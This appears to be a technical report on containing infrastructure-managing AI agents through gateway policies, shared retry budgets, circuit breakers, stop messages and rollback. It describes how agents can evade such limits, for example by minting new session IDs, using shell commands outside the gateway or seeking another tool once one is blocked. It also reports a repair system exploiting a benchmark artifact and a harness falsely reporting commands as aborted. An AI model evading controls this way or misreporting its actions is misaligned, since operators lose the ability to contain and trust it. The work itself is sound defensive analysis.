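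Several of Knight's systems checked orders before they reached the router, but none checked what left it. The 212 orders that went in were ordinary customer orders. To monitor its positions after trades were made, Knight relied on a display called PMON. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened, but PMON couldn't stop the router and sent no automatic alerts. It also didn't show the position limits, so staff had to know them, and on busy days its figures were late and inaccurate.

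That account had a limit of $2 million. If the positions built up evenly, they passed the limit within the first second. An automatic check could have refused further orders then, but the people watching PMON needed 45 minutes, at an average cost of about $10 million a minute. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one trading group.

Knight could have detected the problem before it did any damage. From 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

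Staff also made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to run the old function too. The damage formula assumes a constant rate, so it underestimates the harm when a rushed repair raises the rate.

A circuit breaker that counted failures would not have tripped, because the trades were succeeding. One control the SEC said was missing was a comparison of the orders entering the router with the orders leaving it.

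### Direct and exclusive control

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which covers brokers that connect to exchanges.

The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires brokers to prevent bad orders "by rejecting orders" that would exceed credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. PMON couldn't meet that requirement because it only displayed trades that had already happened. The SEC also faulted Knight for having no adequate control "at a point immediately prior to the submission of orders".

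These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer that trades through a broker can't set its own credit limit. The one exception is that a broker may, by written contract and after a careful review, hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker. It can't hand over the financial limits, and it remains responsible for all the controls.

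The requirement also affects how brokers use suppliers. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, criticises firms that let a trading venue set their financial thresholds on its own, or that rely on a vendor's controls without understanding how they work.

The rule is a good standard for companies whose agents restart servers to copy, though it doesn't apply to them. A limit should block commands at the last practical point before they take effect, and the agent shouldn't be able to raise it. An operator who uses a vendor's gateway should also know exactly what the gateway counts toward the limit.

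### AgentCore Policy: a limit at the gateway

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (March 2026) announced that security and operations teams could set rules at AgentCore's gateway without changing an agent's code. The gateway blocks every tool call unless a rule permits it, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it. If the rules would block every call to a tool, the gateway leaves that tool out of the list it gives the agent.

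The original rules use the Cedar language, which evaluates each request separately. A Cedar rule can forbid restarts on web-1, but it can't forbid only the fourth restart. In August 2026 AWS added temporal policies, which are written in an extension of Cedar called Dogwood and can depend on earlier calls. An operator could now permit `restart_service` only while the agent has requested it no more than three times in the past hour.

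A limit has to count requests, because one that counts completed calls fails when an agent sends several at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives AWS's example of a $5,000 cap on transfers. Three transfers of $2,000 arrive before any has finished. The total of completed transfers is still zero at each check, so a rule that uses that total allows all three. A rule that adds up requests refuses the third. Similarly, an agent that sent ten restarts at once could get all ten past a limit on completed restarts.

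AWS's *Temporal policies* describes other details that affect a restart limit:

- **Sessions.** The gateway counts calls within one session, and the caller supplies the session's ID. A new ID starts a new count, so the operator should have software outside the agent's control create the ID.
- **Rule changes.** Adding or updating a temporal policy ends all open sessions, and the next session starts with no history. An engineer who tightens the limit during an incident therefore also sets the count back to zero.
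- **Time.** A condition can look back 24 hours at most.
- **Location.** Temporal policies don't control requests from a gateway to agents or tools that AgentCore hosts in another AWS account or region.

AgentCore Gateway gained ordinary rate limits on August 6, 2026, according to Kamino's *I tried out the rate limiting feature added to AgentCore Gateway* (2026). *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* (HKU SPACE AI Hub, 2026), a repost of AWS's instructions, shows how to give each caller role a separate allowance for each tool server. Such a limit should carry over to a new session, since the role stays the same.

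AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* recommends using AgentCore Policy to cap retries within a single agent run and a shared circuit breaker to enforce limits across runs. The gateway would check the breaker's state before allowing another retry.

AWS calls this kind of enforcement "a single checkpoint the LLM can't circumvent", but it also says the rules apply to tool traffic that goes through the gateway. In the nginx example, they would govern `restart_service` but neither of the shell commands. The claim holds only if the operator has also removed the agent's other ways to restart nginx. AWS is also describing its own product, and it gives no test of how many harmful commands the gateway stops.

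### OpenKedge: a credential for each approved change

He and Yu (2026), in *OpenKedge*, propose a stricter design in which the agent has no standing cloud credential. A restart would go through these steps:

1. The agent submits a proposal to restart nginx on web-1.
2. A policy engine checks the proposal against the current state of the system and either approves it, rejects it or refers it to a person.
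3. If it approves, the system writes a contract that names the permitted action, the resource and an expiry time.
4. AWS issues a short-lived credential that covers only what the contract allows.
5. The system records the proposal, the decision and the result in one linked log.

The policy engine can use information that a credential doesn't contain. One of He and Yu's example rules stops an agent from changing a business's operating status if the owner has changed it within the past hour and the agent's trust score is below 0.8.

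In the nginx example, `aws ssm send-command` would fail from the shell because the shell would have no credential. The agent could still run `systemctl`, which doesn't need one. The contract also has no field for the number of uses. A credential that lasted two minutes would allow seven restarts at the median agent's pace, or 120 from a script that sent one a second. An operator who wants to allow only one restart has to count restarts somewhere else.

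He and Yu tested OpenKedge with simulated agents and workloads. In one test, an agent proposed deleting a cloud server that looked unused but that other systems needed. In another, an agent proposed shrinking a cluster during peak traffic. The policy engine rejected both after checking live data on dependencies and traffic. He and Yu also submitted 10,000 proposals at once, and repeated runs produced identical decisions. Policy checks took 11 milliseconds on average, and the system handled up to 3,200 changes a second.

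The speed figures are more informative than the safety results. Two scenarios show that the engine can apply a rule written for a danger someone foresaw, and He and Yu acknowledge that people have to write the rules by hand. They don't report how often the engine blocks safe changes or how it compares with ordinary permissions. They also assume that nobody tampers with the policy engine or its log. OpenKedge tries to limit what an agent can do after malicious text misleads it, but doesn't try to stop the text from misleading it.

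### What OWASP and governments ask for

In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published a list of ten risks for AI agents. One is "Cascading Failures", in which false signals spread through automated systems and do increasing harm (OWASP, 2025). *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a summary by the security company Aikido, lists the remedies as isolation between systems, rate limits, circuit breakers and testing of multi-step plans before deployment.

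*OWASP ASI08*, from another security vendor, PointGuard AI, puts circuit breakers between the planner, which decides what to do, and the executor, which does it. It also calls for giving agents credentials only when they need them. In a simple agent, the model is the planner and the harness runs the tools. A breaker between them could cover shell commands as well as `restart_service`, but it would miss commands repeated inside a script.

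The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued the guidance jointly on May 1, 2026. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls it the first cybersecurity guidance from these countries specifically about agents.

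The guidance also warns against checking permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can later exploit an outdated approval. Checking each command would also let an operator withdraw permission while an agent is running. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an agent that installs security patches has write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. A credential that covered only the patching task would block the deletion.

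In another scenario, which resembles a retry storm, a small flaw makes several agents repeatedly replan and hand tasks to each other, and their tool calls increase until they strain the system. Both scenarios are hypothetical, so they illustrate the agencies' concerns but don't show how common such failures are.

The guidance's main instruction, as TinyFish quotes it, is to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices mature. Taken literally, the advice on low-risk tasks rules out the agent in the nginx example, because giving an agent administrator rights on a production server is not low-risk. Organisations that use such an agent can still follow the advice on access by giving the agent a tool that can only restart services instead of a full shell.

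### The costs of enforcement outside the agent

AWS argues that limits should be enforced outside the agent because an operator can't trust the model's plan. Checks inside each tool are more robust than prompts, but they become hard to audit when an organisation has many tools. However, enforcing limits outside the agent adds delay, relies on less information about the task and sometimes blocks good work.

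The delay is usually small. OpenKedge adds 11 milliseconds per call, less than a thousandth of the 17 seconds between a median agent's commands. A script that made 1,000 calls one after another would take 11 seconds longer. InfoQ notes that Dogwood's checks can slow down as a session's history grows. An agent that works all day may therefore wait longer for each check than one that finishes in five minutes.

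A bigger problem is that the points that catch the most commands tend to have the least information about why the agent sent them. The harness has the user's request and the results of earlier attempts. The gateway receives a request to restart nginx on web-1, perhaps with a short history of similar calls, and systemd receives only the restart.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to restart nginx on 40 machines after a security update. A gateway limit of three restarts an hour stops the job at the fourth machine, although every restart was intended. Counting restarts per machine fixes this case, but then the agent could restart all 40 machines three times an hour. The operator could instead approve a larger allowance for that one job, as long as the agent can't grant it to itself.

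If a gateway wrongly refused 1% of commands, an agent running non-stop at the median pace would meet about 51 wrong refusals a day. Sending each one to a person would soon cause the approval fatigue that AWS warns about. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) recommends layers of containment, from a sandbox around the process out to limits on API calls and spending, but notes that tighter containment also makes an agent less capable. Coarse rules block safe actions, while very fine ones take a lot of work to maintain.

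Rules that keep a count are also harder to check for mistakes. AWS can analyse Cedar rules mathematically and detect, for example, a rule that can never permit anything. This analysis doesn't work on Dogwood's temporal conditions, which an operator needs for a restart limit. LOG_ONLY mode partly makes up for this, because the operator can review what a rule would have refused before enforcing it.

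The operator also has to decide in advance what happens when a gateway fails. If it lets every command through, the limit disappears, possibly in the middle of an outage. If it refuses everything, the agent can't help with repairs, including repairs to the gateway. A reasonable compromise is to keep allowing reads, refuse restarts and deletions, and give engineers a separate emergency login that the agent can't use.

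## Limits shared by many agents

Suppose a company runs 100 agents, and each may retry a failing command three times. If the control plane goes down, the agents can send 300 retries on top of their 100 first attempts, even though every agent has kept to its retry budget.

The failures that separate circuit breakers allow add up in the same way. If each of 100 agents has its own breaker that opens after three failures, the agents can send 300 failing commands before all the breakers have opened. If each breaker then stays open for a minute, together they let through almost 90 test commands a minute at the median pace on the Harvard cluster. A single shared breaker would open after three failures, plus any commands already sent, and then let through one test command a minute.

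### Separate limits for 10, 100 and 1,000 clients

When Brooker split the same simulated traffic among more clients, their separate circuit breakers opened too early and their separate token buckets emptied too slowly.

The clients' buckets of retry tokens empty slowly because each client starts with a full one. Suppose each bucket holds five tokens, each retry uses one, and a client may retry a command at most twice. During an outage, the clients run 10,000 commands and every attempt fails.

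| Clients | Commands per client | Retries in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5,000 |

Without token buckets, there would be 20,000 retries. 1,000 separate buckets would still allow a quarter of them, while one shared bucket of 50 tokens would allow 50 retries, regardless of the number of clients.

The breakers open early because each client estimates the failure rate from only its own few calls. Suppose a breaker opens when at least 20% of recent calls have failed, and the true failure rate is 10%. A client that looks at 100 calls has about a 0.2% chance of reaching that threshold, while a client that looks at 10 calls has a 26% chance.

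Brooker expects this to matter most where there are many short-lived clients that each do little work, which describes agents well. If a company creates a new agent for every task, each one starts with a full bucket and no record of recent failures.

A breaker that pools results from many agents collects data much faster. At the median pace, 100 agents send 353 commands a minute, so a shared breaker would reach the Java library's minimum of 100 calls in 17 seconds, compared with 28 minutes for one agent's breaker.

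A shared breaker lets one agent's mistakes block all the others. Three failures from a single agent may mean only that it is using the wrong address. The operator can reduce this risk by requiring failures from at least three different agents before the breaker opens.

### Local, shared and hierarchical limits

A local limit applies to one agent, and a shared limit applies to all agents combined. A hierarchical limit combines the two, so a command must pass both.

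| Limit for 100 agents | Most retries in total | Most retries by one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Local: 3 each | 300 | 3 |
| Shared: 20 in total | 20 | 20 |
| Hierarchical: 3 each and 20 in total | 20 | 3 |

If agents have only a shared retry limit, one agent stuck in a loop can use up all the retries. AWS's *AGENTREL08-BP03 Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation* warns about such a "noisy agent" and recommends dedicated resources for each priority level. An operator could likewise reserve some retries for the agents that repair production.

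Agyemang and colleagues built a proxy that applies a shared limit to model calls. After an error, it halves the number of calls the agents may have in progress between them, then raises the number gradually while replies are fast. When its breaker is half-open, one call tests recovery for all the agents. The researchers believe all 11 of their original agents would have finished if they had started five seconds apart, because the model provider had enough total capacity for them.

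An AWS example reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub sets a hierarchical limit at the AgentCore gateway. Users with the "Basic" role share 100 requests a minute, and each may send at most 20. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* explains that a request must pass every limit that applies to it. The gateway therefore refuses a user's 21st request in a minute even if the group has 80 left, and refuses all further requests from the group once its members have used all 100.

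These limits count all requests, not just retries. A hundred agents at the median pace would use up the group's allowance in 17 seconds of ordinary work. If the operator raises the allowance to fit that work, it will do little to slow the agents when their commands start failing, because they may well continue at the same pace. The operator therefore still needs a separate limit on retries.

AWS's instructions also show how easily a shared limit can cover the wrong group. If an agent passes on its user's identity, its calls count toward that user's allowance. If it logs in under its own identity, the user limits don't apply to it, and the operator has to write one for the agent. A limit based on request ID would be useless because every request would get its own allowance.

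AgentCore applies rate limits before its access rules, so a call that the rules forbid still uses up some of the shared allowance. An agent that keeps requesting a forbidden tool could block agents that have permission to use it. AWS's remedy is to set the rate to zero for callers that the rules would refuse. A change to a rate limit can take 30 seconds to reach the gateway, during which 100 agents would send about 176 commands.

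### AWS's cap per run and shared breaker

AWS recommends limiting retries with both a cap within each agent run and a circuit breaker shared across all runs. The breaker keeps its state in a fast shared store, such as atomic counters in DynamoDB or in-memory data in ElastiCache. AWS warns against assuming that limits on single runs protect the whole system.

Despite its name, this breaker works more like a shared retry budget. It counts retries across all runs and refuses more when the total reaches a limit. It doesn't block first attempts, so 100 agents could still each send a first command to a service that was down. AWS doesn't suggest a limit or explain when the count should reset.

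Connecting the two levels takes more work than the guidance implies. It tells operators to feed the breaker's state into AgentCore Policy, but according to AWS's *Schema constraints*, an ordinary policy can use only the tool call's input as context. Something would have to add the breaker's state to that input. The agent shouldn't do this, because it could enter "closed" by mistake.

An interceptor is probably simpler. AWS's *Agents layer* describes interceptors as code that runs at the gateway and can change or block tool calls. The operator could write one that checks the shared counter before each retry.

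AgentCore's temporal policies can't replace the shared counter, because they count only within one session. AWS extends a session along a chain of AgentCore gateways and agents, so a single count can cover an agent and the agents it calls, but not 100 agents that people started separately.

Dogwood, the language behind those policies, is open source, so an operator could in principle build a history that spans all the agents. But InfoQ reports that AWS intends the published interpreter for testing, not production. The operator would also have to supply trustworthy timestamps and durable storage, and keep different customers' histories apart.

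### Two agents and one remaining retry

A shared counter introduces a fault that separate counters don't have. Suppose the shared budget has one retry left, and agents A and B have each just tried a restart that failed. Each agent's harness reads the counter before retrying.

| Step | Harness A | Harness B | Retries left in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 1 | | 1 |
| 2 | | Reads 1 | 1 |
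| 3 | Writes 0, sends the restart | | 0 |
| 4 | | Writes 0, sends the restart | 0 |

The agents have made two retries with a budget of one. The counter ends at zero, as it would have after one retry, so nobody who checks it later can see the mistake.

An atomic decrement prevents this. The store checks the counter and subtracts from it in one step, which no other request can interrupt.

```
# Unsafe: another harness can read the counter between the two steps
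left = store.read("retries")
if left >= 1:
    store.write("retries", left - 1)
    send(command)

# Safe: the store checks and subtracts in one step
if store.subtract_if_at_least("retries", 1):
    send(command)
```

The store now finishes A's request before starting B's, so A gets the last retry and B is refused. A plain decrement with no check also works if the harness uses the value the store returns. A receives 0 and sends its restart, while B receives −1 and doesn't. If the harness reads the value first and decrements afterwards, both agents can read 1 and send a restart.

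Outages make the race more likely because many agents fail at the same moment and then check the counter together. The harness should also subtract each retry from the counter before it sends the command, just as the transfer cap described earlier has to count requests. Otherwise, if commands take 30 seconds to time out, all 100 agents can pass the check before the harness has counted a single retry.

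The network can also lose the store's reply, so the harness has no record of whether the store deducted a retry from the budget. The harness can safely repeat the request, because at worst the store deducts a retry that no agent made.

Some limits apply to an amount that nobody knows until the command has finished, such as the number of files a script will delete. The harness can then reserve the largest amount the command may use and return whatever is left unused afterwards. For example, if several agents share a limit of 20 deletions a day and agent A reserves 15, the store rejects agent B's request for 10. If A's script deletes only six files, the harness returns nine and B can go ahead. Something also has to stop A's script at 15 deletions, because otherwise it could exceed its reservation and push the agents over their shared limit.

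If A crashes, its reservation stays in place. An expiry time could release the reservation while A's script is still running. The harness should confirm that the script has stopped and count the files it deleted before returning any of the reservation to the shared limit.

Agyemang and colleagues had a related bug in their proxy. They first limited simultaneous calls with a semaphore, a counter that makes callers wait for a free place, and changed its value by hand while calls were in progress. Under load, the limit silently stopped working. They replaced the semaphore with a counter protected by a lock, which lets only one task change it at a time. The lock is enough there because every call goes through that one proxy process. Agents that run on separate machines without a common proxy need the shared store to ensure that the count is changed by only one agent at a time.

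### Budget overruns in the Token Budgets study

Khan (2026) tested the race with real model calls in *Token Budgets*. Three agents ran at once and shared a budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units, so the budget covered two calls but not three. Khan ran each version 30 times.

| How the agents shared the budget | Budget | Calls allowed, out of 3 | Spent | Runs over budget |
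|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter, with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split among the agents in advance | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split among the agents in advance | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Without the lock, each agent checked the budget before its call and recorded the cost afterwards. All three agents checked before any of them had recorded a cost, so all three calls went ahead.

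Khan set the model to give nearly identical replies each time, so the score of 30 out of 30 is close to one run repeated 30 times. Khan presents the result as a demonstration of how the race works. It doesn't show how often real agents hit the race, and the same code would not have overspent with a budget of 69 or more.

The safe versions blocked some calls that would have fit within the budget. Each agent reserved 31 units for a call that used 23, so the locked counter allowed only one call when there was room for two. Splitting 60 units three ways gave each agent 20, too little for any call. Splitting also works badly for retry budgets, because 20 retries divided among 100 agents gives each agent a fifth of a retry.

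Khan's main proposal is a library for the Rust programming language. A program that copies a budget or spends the same one twice won't compile, so a programmer can't forget the protection. This protection works only within one process. For agents on several machines, Khan outlines a central service that lends out parts of the budget, but leaves the full version to future work.

Returning unused budget also depends on an accurate report of what the command used. Khan simulated a model provider that reported half the true usage, and 666 of 1,000 sessions overspent. For a limit on deletions, the harness should therefore take the count from the file system or the control plane, not from the agent's summary.

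In another of Khan's tests, agents ran in the agent framework CrewAI with a limit of five steps, but the limit never took effect. With the Llama 3.3 70B model, all ten runs ended in errors. The model sometimes wrote malformed tool calls, which the provider rejected, and CrewAI's retries ran out before the step counter could reach five. Stronger models make this mistake less often, but a limit that counts only completed steps will still miss any attempt that fails before completion. Counting each attempt as it starts is safer.

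Khan also collected 63 confirmed incidents in which agents overran a budget for model calls. They come from 21 open-source projects, each with at least 1,000 GitHub stars and either a budget setting or a reported issue about runaway costs. Khan searched the projects' issue trackers for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway", found 167 candidates and kept 110. The 47 of these that were not confirmed incidents were mostly gaps developers acknowledged or features users requested. In the most expensive incident, one user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending.

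Khan's collection shows that overruns recur in many independent projects, but not how often they happen. Khan chose projects partly because they had the problem, and had no count of the agents that ran without trouble. In a separate check of 20 popular projects, chosen without the cost filter, Khan found at least one report of a likely overrun in 12, but this doesn't measure what share of agents overrun.

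Khan attributed 27 of the 110 entries to retry loops and 11 to agents delegating work to other agents. These causes are less certain than the incidents themselves, because a second reader agreed only moderately with the categories.

All of this concerns money spent on model calls, not damage to infrastructure. In the race experiment, each run overspent by less than a hundredth of a cent. The same race could cause an extra interruption if the agents shared a budget for restarts, or lose data if they shared one for deletions.

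### When the shared counter is unreachable

A harness that can't reach the shared store can either refuse every command (fail closed) or allow every command (fail open), the same options an operator has when a gateway fails.

Google's cloud outage in June 2025 shows the harm that refusing every request can do. Service Control, the program whose restarts overloaded a database, checks API requests against quotas and policies. According to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), Google had added a new quota check on May 29 without proper error handling. A policy change on June 12 triggered the fault. Service Control then crashed repeatedly around the world, as TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* describes, and customers' requests failed with error 503.

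Google Cloud's *RESOLVED* reports that the incident lasted three hours. Engineers bypassed the faulty quota check, which restored most regions within two hours. According to BTW Media, the failure didn't directly affect infrastructure that was already running. A website could therefore stay up, but an agent might have been unable to add a server to it or change its configuration.

Cyber Security News reports that Google then promised to make Service Control fail open, so that requests still go through when a check fails. Failing open makes sense for a quota, where the main risk is that some customers use more than their share for a while, but it makes much less sense for a limit on deletions.

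AWS's gateway rate limits also fail open by default, and AWS warns customers not to rely on them alone for security. The gateway lets a request through if it can't find the information that a limit depends on, so an agent whose login doesn't include a role could presumably escape a role-based limit even while the limiter is working normally. Temporal policies instead refuse any request that has no session ID.

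The store that holds the shared counter can fail in the same outage that makes the agents retry. In October 2025, AWS's DynamoDB lost its network addresses in one region for 2 hours and 37 minutes. An operator who had followed AWS's advice and kept the counter in DynamoDB there would have lost access to it just as commands began to fail. If the harness failed open, 100 agents at the median pace could have sent about 55,000 commands during the outage with no shared limit. If it failed closed, none of them could have helped with repairs. Operators should therefore keep the counter in a different region from the system it protects, or at least on a different system.

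The compromise suggested earlier for a failed gateway, which allows reads and refuses restarts and deletions, can also leave room for a few repairs.

| Command | With the counter unreachable | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read, such as a status check | Allow, at a slower pace | It changes nothing, and people need the information |
| Repair, such as starting a stopped service | Allow a few from a reserve | Refusing may prolong the outage |
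| Other change, such as a deployment | Refuse | It can usually wait |
| Deletion | Refuse, or ask a person | Nobody may be able to undo it |

The operator should list in advance which commands count as repairs, because an agent could call almost anything a repair. `systemctl start nginx` is a good candidate for the list because, unlike a restart, it can't interrupt a healthy server.

The gateway should reserve part of the shared budget while the store is still working. Giving each agent its own reserve, even of one repair, would allow 100 repairs. Suppose the operator runs four copies of the gateway and each holds five repairs. If the store goes down, the agents can make 20 repairs between them without exceeding the shared limit. One copy may run out while another still has some left, but keeping the total exact is worth that small drawback.

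When gateways share a breaker, each one can remember the last state it read from the store. If the breaker was open when a gateway lost contact with the store, that gateway should keep blocking changes until the store returns or a person closes the breaker. The gateways also need backoff with jitter when they reconnect, or they may overload the store as soon as it comes back.

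## What happens after an agent is stopped

A breaker or budget that refuses an agent's next command has no effect on the commands the agent has already sent. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's order system from version 2.3 to version 2.4, which keeps customers' addresses in a new column of the orders table. The shop has six web servers, and the migration has ten steps:

1. Take the deployment lock, so that nobody else can deploy
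2. Take a snapshot of the database
3. Add the new column
4. Start a job that copies old addresses into it
5. Update web-1, web-2 and web-3
6. Update web-4, web-5 and web-6
7. Check that the copying job has finished
8. Switch all six servers to the new column
9. Delete the old column
10. Release the deployment lock

At step 6 the control plane starts to fail. The agent tries to update web-4 three times, the breaker opens, and the gateway refuses the fourth attempt. The copying job from step 4 still has 20 minutes to run.

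| Left behind | State at the refusal | What somebody has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Copying job | Running | Let it finish or cancel it |
| web-4 | Unknown, because one attempt timed out | Find out which version it runs |
| web-1 to web-3 | Version 2.4 | Go back to 2.3, or finish the other three |
| New column | Partly filled | Keep it or remove it |
| Deployment lock | Held by the agent | Release it, but not yet |

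Cleanup after an agent is stopped has to happen in the right order. If someone removes a new column while a job is still writing to it, the job fails. If someone releases the deployment lock first, a colleague can deploy to a half-updated group of servers. But if the agent's run ends and nobody releases the lock, an engineer with an urgent fix can't deploy it.

If both versions can work with the old column, the shop can keep trading in this mixed state while people decide what to do. That is a good reason to put the irreversible step, deleting the old column, near the end. If the plan had deleted it at step 3, the refusal at step 6 would have left three servers unable to read addresses.

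### Making a stop hold everywhere

Card S2 in Joshi's *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* requires that a harness start no tools and send no requests to the model after it accepts a stop. The harness must also stop any helper agents and withdraw open approval requests. Otherwise, an engineer who clicks "Allow" on an old prompt could run another step of a migration that everyone thinks has stopped. A harness that checks for a stop only once per step can still start a tool after the stop, so it is safer to check before every tool and every model request.

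Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, passed tests of those rules but broke another rule on the card, that the harness must give the model only true information. Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in Crewroom's one-shot mode, which handles a single request and exits. Crewroom immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command kept running and finished. In a similar test, Crewroom reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but that command also finished.

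An agent that believed either report might run the command again. Crewroom has a better message, "outcome unknown, check before repeating", for calls that a crash interrupts. That message would also suit an interrupted command, unless the harness has confirmed that the process is dead.

A harness can kill processes on its own machine, but killing the program that sent a request doesn't cancel work that a remote system has accepted. To stop the copying job, the harness has to send the database a cancel request and then check that the job has stopped, so it needs a record of the job that survives the agent's run. Another of Joshi's cards requires the harness to log every command with side effects before it starts. That log would at least show an engineer where to look.

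### What the refusal should tell the agent

If the gateway returns only "Error: request failed", the model can't tell a deliberate refusal from another fault in the control plane. It may repeat the update, or try it through the shell. A more useful refusal gives the reason, the scope, the time of the next attempt and someone to ask:

```
Refused: update web-4 to version 2.4. The gateway sent nothing.
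Earlier: one attempt timed out and may have taken effect.
Reason:  the control plane failed three times in a row.
Scope:   no deployments to any web server, by any tool.
         Reads still work.
Retry:   one test update, not before 14:32.
Ask:     the on-call engineer, through page_oncall.
```

The scope in the stop message should describe the forbidden effect rather than the tool. An agent told only that `deploy_tool` is unavailable may well look for another tool that does the same thing. The message can't enforce the stop, but it can prevent the agent from misunderstanding what is forbidden. In the ShiftGuard tests described earlier, agents rarely repeated an unsafe command when they were told which condition had failed.

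Any retry time given to a stopped agent must be real. Joshi's rule for model providers is to show only reset times that the provider has stated, and the same rule makes sense here. If only a person can close the breaker, an agent told to wait five minutes will try again in five minutes. A temporary stop also shouldn't sound permanent. Joshi describes a stop that closed an approval request and reached the model as "denied, do not retry", although nobody had denied the request.

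*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) uses refusals to improve an agent's next plan. One agent proposes a repair, and ordinary software checks its scope, its type and whether it conflicts with other work. If the plan fails a check, the software returns the constraint the plan violated, and the agent can try again, up to a total of three attempts. Without that limit, detailed refusals could start a retry loop. The agent can propose only seven kinds of action, so it can't run an arbitrary command even if it ignores the explanation.

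### Whether a rollback counts against the limit

If the agent now decides to return web-1, web-2 and web-3 to version 2.3, the limit that stopped it determines whether it can.

| Limit reached | Effect on the rollback |
|---|---|
| Retry budget | Each command gets one attempt, with no retry if it fails |
| Circuit breaker | The breaker refuses the rollback too |
| Change limit | The rollback stops when the allowance runs out |
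| Step limit | The run has ended, so somebody else must do it |

A change limit can make things worse by stopping a rollback partway. With a limit of eight attempted server changes a day, the agent would have two left after its three successful updates and three attempts on web-4. It could restore web-1 and web-2, but web-3 would stay on the new version.

An operator can avoid this by reserving one undo for every change. With a limit of eight, the agent could start only four changes, leaving four slots to reverse them. Once someone accepts a change as final, its reserved slot becomes available again. This halves how much unfinished work an agent can have at one time, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

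An exception for repairs also gives an agent a way around the limit, since it could update and restore the same server all day. Some repairs are also dangerous. Restoring the snapshot from step 2, for example, would erase every order customers had placed since it was taken. The exception should cover only specific commands, as with the repairs allowed when a shared counter is unreachable. When the agent updates web-1 from version 2.3 to 2.4, the harness can record "set web-1 to version 2.3" as the reverse command and later allow exactly that command, once, if web-1 still runs 2.4.

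The open breaker also needs an exception to let the rollback through, but the rollback will probably fail if the control plane is still failing. The harness should therefore try it on one of the three servers before the other two.

### Undoing failed repairs

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system that undoes an agent's repair if the repair makes things worse. It works on Kubernetes clusters. Before each attempt, STRATUS records the state of the cluster. The agent then runs up to 20 commands, and STRATUS compares a severity score from before and after:

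severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service commitments + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

where the weights *w* are positive. If the score is no higher than before, the changes stay. If it is higher, STRATUS reverses the changes one by one, starting with the latest. In one of the paper's examples, a bad software image raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. STRATUS refuses commands that it can't reverse, or replaces them with ones that it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

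Chen and colleagues tested three versions with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 73 s |
| Retries without undo | 3 | 1,222 s |
| Retries with undo | 9 | 812 s |

Across 13 problems, retries alone solved one more, while retries from a restored state solved seven more. The sample is small, but the difference is large and suggests that failed repairs often spoil the next attempt. A retry budget limits how many times an agent can make the damage worse, but it doesn't undo the damage between attempts.

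STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems on a second benchmark. In eight problems, however, it exploited the injected fault's disappearance when the affected program restarted. Chen and colleagues warn that this may not work on real faults.

The guarantee that repairs never leave the system worse also depends on how well the severity score detects damage. An agent that deleted nginx's configuration from a running server would raise no alert, so STRATUS would keep the change. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during a repair attempt, and customers would still suffer while severity was at 30. STRATUS lets only one agent write at a time and assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly. If an engineer fixed something by hand during the attempt, undoing the attempt could erase the fix.

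*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) retested STRATUS with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 90 problems. STRATUS repaired 78.5% of failures, the highest rate in the study, which the researchers credit to its undo-and-retry design. Claude Code, using the same model, was close behind at 75.6%. When the researchers added brief, unrelated disturbances, such as a restarting program or a few lost packets, STRATUS fell to 61.1% while Claude Code stayed at about 76%. The STRATUS and *SREGym* studies share several authors. Undo clearly helped the older model, but this comparison doesn't show how much it adds to a stronger one.

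### Holding back what cannot be undone

STRATUS refuses irreversible commands. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, delay them instead. Atomix groups related commands into a transaction, meaning a set of changes that should all take effect or all be abandoned, and treats three kinds of command differently:

- It runs reversible commands at once and reverses them if the transaction fails.
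- It holds back changes that can wait, such as writes to local files, and applies them at the end.
- It keeps irreversible commands behind a gate until the rest of the transaction is ready.

In the migration, the server updates would run immediately, and the deletion of the old column would wait behind the gate. Atomix also waits until no more earlier work on the same resource can arrive, so the deletion couldn't start before the copying job had finished. A refusal at step 6 would cancel the deletion and trigger the reverse commands for the servers, if the breaker let them through.

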